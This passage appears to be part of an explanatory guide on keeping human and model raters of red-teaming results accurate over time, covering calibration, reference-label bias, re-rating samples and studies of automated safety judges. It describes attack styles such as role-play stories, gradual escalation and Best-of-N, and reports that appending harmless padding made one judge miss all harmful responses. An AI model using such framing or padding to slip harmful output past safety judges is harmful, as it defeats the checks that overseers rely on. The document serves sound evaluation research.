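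Rewriting a vague rule may achieve more than further training. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes an exam rule under which answers needed a "thorough and accurate explanation" with details that "clearly support the argument". Under the revised rule, they needed the required concept and two supporting details. Such changes improved agreement between raters by up to 30%. A red-teaming rule could likewise replace "dangerous information" with "at least one correct step towards the requested harm". But a precise rule can exclude harms the developer cares about, such as encouragement to commit a crime, so experts should check it against real responses before raters use it.

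### Discussion can raise agreement without accuracy

Many projects train raters by having them discuss examples together. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), a paper on automated data analysis, raters went through a pilot set as a group and agreed on how to apply each criterion. According to the paper, this made the ratings more consistent, but raters can also become more consistent by adopting the same mistake.

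In a hypothetical example, twelve raters judge ten role-play responses, all of them harmful under the written policy. Six raters call all ten harmful, and the other six call them harmless. Two randomly chosen raters agree 45% of the time, and half the labels are correct. In the calibration meeting, an experienced rater persuades the others that nobody could use instructions from a burglar's story. All twelve raters now call the responses harmless, which raises agreement to 100% but lowers accuracy to zero.

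Labelling together may also raise agreement without improving accuracy. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend shared online sessions because agreement was highest when raters labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other. Their study had no reference labels, so it can't show that those labels were more accurate.

Discussion is still useful for finding gaps in the rules. Raters should submit their own labels before it starts, and someone with authority over the policy should settle disputes using reference labels. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* planned a meeting with a senior annotator if agreement scores differed significantly halfway through the project. That check would catch raters whose judgments had diverged, but it would miss drift that the whole panel shared.

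### Keep the bias out of the reference labels

Reference labels can pass a shared bias on to raters who have never seen the attacks. Suppose the true success rate is 30%, but the first cohort's standard has slipped and its raters now report 22%. The most experienced of them write the reference labels, and new raters train until they match those labels. The new raters therefore start at 22% while scoring perfectly on the anchors. If they later slip by the same 8 points, they will report 14%.

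Exam scoring can have this problem too. At ETS, the experts who agree on reference scores can include senior raters who have consistently met performance standards. Senior raters know the scoring rules well, but in red-teaming they would also tend to have the most exposure to the attack style, and the project would have selected them for agreeing with the existing standard.

Routine maintenance of the pre-scored answers can make rater bias harder to detect. ETS flagged an answer if too few raters gave it the reference score, with a threshold of 80% for answers scored 0 or 1. If a panel has become lenient, this check will flag the answers that reveal the leniency. ETS had an expert review each flagged answer and did not treat poor statistics alone as a reason to remove it. A red-teaming project should take at least as much care before removing an answer.

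The best protection is to have experts with little recent exposure set the reference labels before the main work begins, and to keep those labels permanently. Every few months, a different group of experts can relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. This is expensive, and the experts may disagree because the policy is unclear rather than because standards have changed. Recording their reasons makes it easier to tell which.

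### When to retrain and when to re-rate

Retraining raters improves their future labels but doesn't correct earlier ones. *Marking and moderation*, another UK government guide, explains that exam boards can stop a marker whose marks fall outside an agreed tolerance until they have retrained, and can also re-mark or adjust the work they have already marked. The rule proposed below extends this to cases where the whole panel's ratings shift together. No red-teaming project has tested it.

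| What the checks show | Raters | Old labels |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is outside the tolerance on one style | Pause that rater on the style, retrain and retest | Re-rate that rater's work on the style since the last passed check |
| Most raters have moved in the same direction | Check the reference labels, then retrain everyone | Have newcomers re-rate a random sample from each week; re-rate or correct the rest if the shift could change a decision |
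| Raters disagree more, with no common direction | Clarify the rule | Re-rate borderline responses |
| The written rule has changed | Train everyone on the new rule | Re-rate a sample under the new rule before comparing periods |
| Anchors are stable, but ratings of old responses have changed | Replace the anchors, which raters may recognise | Treat it as a shift by the whole panel |

The amount of drift tolerated should depend on the decision the scores will inform. In one case study, ETS mixed 2,000 answers from the previous three years into current work and flagged a question if, for any original score, the average new score had moved by more than 0.25 on a five-point scale. A shift of the same share of the range on a yes-or-no scale would be about 6 percentage points. McCaffrey and colleagues stress that no single threshold suits every test. If a developer will release a model only when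 the attack success rate is below 10%, a shift of 3 percentage points may matter when the rate is near 10% but be harmless when it is 40%.

Re-rating a sample first can save a lot of work. On the schedule above, four weeks of role-play produces 3,420 ordinary labels, which is almost a full week's work for all twelve raters. A random sample of 400 would estimate the success rate with a standard error of about 2 points.

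Donoghue and Sgammato show that a standard before-and-after comparison can show drift where there is none, or miss real drift, depending on which old items people re-score. For example, raters might call 100 of 700 old responses harmful and the other 600 harmless. On a second reading, their standard has not changed, but they judge some borderline cases differently. They call 70 of the first 100 harmful, along with 30 of the other 600, so the total is still 100. But if the project re-rates only 100 responses from each group, the harmful count drops from 100 to about 75, and the raters seem to have become much more lenient.

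A simple random sample avoids this problem. Donoghue and Sgammato's method works with uneven samples but requires a second rating from the original period. In the example, if a second rater confirmed 70% of the harmful labels in week one and raters confirm 70% again in week eight, the comparison shows no drift. In their simulations, such comparisons detected drift well and rarely raised false alarms.

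### Hide the attack prompt

Raters who never see the attack can't get used to its wording. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a test of automated judges, gave its human labellers the original harmful request and the model's response, but not the altered prompt the attack had produced. For the burglary attack, the rater would see a plain request for instructions and the story the model wrote.

Hiding the prompt should work best for attacks that leave little trace in the response, such as GCG's strings of characters. It is less useful for role-play, because the persona, such as a retired burglar, appears in the response too. The study hid the prompt for all its labels, so it can't show whether doing so changes them.

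The rater also loses context. If the attacker pasted in instructions and asked for a translation, the response may add nothing the attacker did not already have. The meaning of an answer like "Yes, that would work" depends on the question. Gradual escalation is even harder to judge, because the harm may be spread over a long conversation, and the dialogues in STAR averaged more than 16 turns. Some of STAR's raters also objected when a model failed to challenge a hateful statement by the user, a failure they couldn't have noticed from the response alone.

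One compromise is to collect two labels. The rater first judges the response next to the plain request, then sees the full conversation and confirms or changes the label. This takes longer, and the first label may influence the second. A project could also show the full prompt to a randomly chosen half of the raters for each response, and the other half only the plain request. If the two groups' labels differ more as raters see more of the same attack style, the wording of the attack is probably contributing to the bias.

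### Use a model as the judge

Using a model to judge each response in a separate conversation seems to remove the exposure effect, because the last three hundred burglar stories aren't in its context. But researchers who tested model judges directly on attacks found that they have style biases of their own.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 model responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. New human labels for the stories all matched the original ones. But the HarmBench judge, a model trained to detect harmful responses, missed 36% of the harmful stories, compared with 12% of the harmful originals. This was the largest increase they found from a change in style. Another judge, LLaMA Guard, did not miss more harmful responses than before, but it raised more false alarms.

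The 0.24 difference is only 12 extra misses out of 50 harmful responses, so its exact size is uncertain, but it would still distort a comparison of attacks. If two attacks each succeed 20% of the time, and one produces stories while the other produces ordinary answers, the HarmBench judge would, at its measured error rates, report success rates of 24% for the stories and 35% for the ordinary answers. The result for human raters is more encouraging, but it does not show how someone would judge the stories after reading hundreds of them.

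Padding had an even larger effect. When Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless answer to the end of each response, the share of harmful responses that a judge called WildGuard missed rose from 2% to 100%. The burglar's story also surrounds one useful paragraph with harmless text, but that text is part of the same story.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four judges on attacks against four models, using 6,642 human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful did not fix this. For one judge and one model, the chance of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. Averaging several judges did not help much, and on some types of request the judges were almost unanimously wrong.

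"Coin flip" overstates how badly these judges would do in ordinary use. The researchers collected human labels only for responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so their sample left out the obvious refusals that make up most attack results. All four judges date from 2024. False alarms are still a serious problem, because some attacks make thousands of attempts and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. One such attack, Best-of-N, had the highest success rate on one model by the judge's labels, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

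Newer models seem to do better, though still unevenly. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied Garak, a program that attacks language models and scores the results, mostly with simple text-matching rules. When Grok-4.1 rescored the same responses, it disagreed with Garak on more than 5% of them in 22 of 25 attack categories. Measured against a separate GPT-5.2 judge, Garak's scoring was 72% accurate, Grok-4.1's was 89%, and a majority vote of three models was 88%. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human on 93% of 200 responses, but this is a limited check because the human was one of the researchers.

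Average accuracy hides large differences between attack styles. Grok-4.1 was right 96% of the time on an attack in which the model plays the user's grandmother, but only 75% of the time on one that automatically refines its prompts. Replacing human raters with this model could add a new bias to a comparison of the two attacks. Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of evaluator can move a reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, so switching judges halfway through a project could distort the results more than drift would.

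A model judge can also inherit the exposure effect if its developers train it on labels from a lenient panel. Exam scoring carries a similar risk because, according to McCaffrey and colleagues, ETS builds and evaluates all its automated scoring to predict human ratings.

A model judge is more useful as a second measurement that stays the same over time, so the team should keep its exact version and prompt fixed. If either must change, *OLAF* (2025), a guide to labelling software data with language models, recommends rerunning the judge on 50 to 100 items that at least two experts have labelled. People should also keep reviewing a sample of ordinary cases, not only the disagreements, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends.

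Suppose the fixed judge's labels give a success rate 5 points higher than the human panel's for both role-play and escalation in the first week. By the eighth week, the gap is 13 points for role-play and still 5 for escalation. The raters may have become lenient towards role-play, or attackers may have started writing stories that lead the judge to label failed attacks as successful. To find out, the project can put a random sample of first-week role-play responses back into the human queue. The judge's labels for those responses are already on record, so if the gap on them has also grown to 13 points, the raters have changed.
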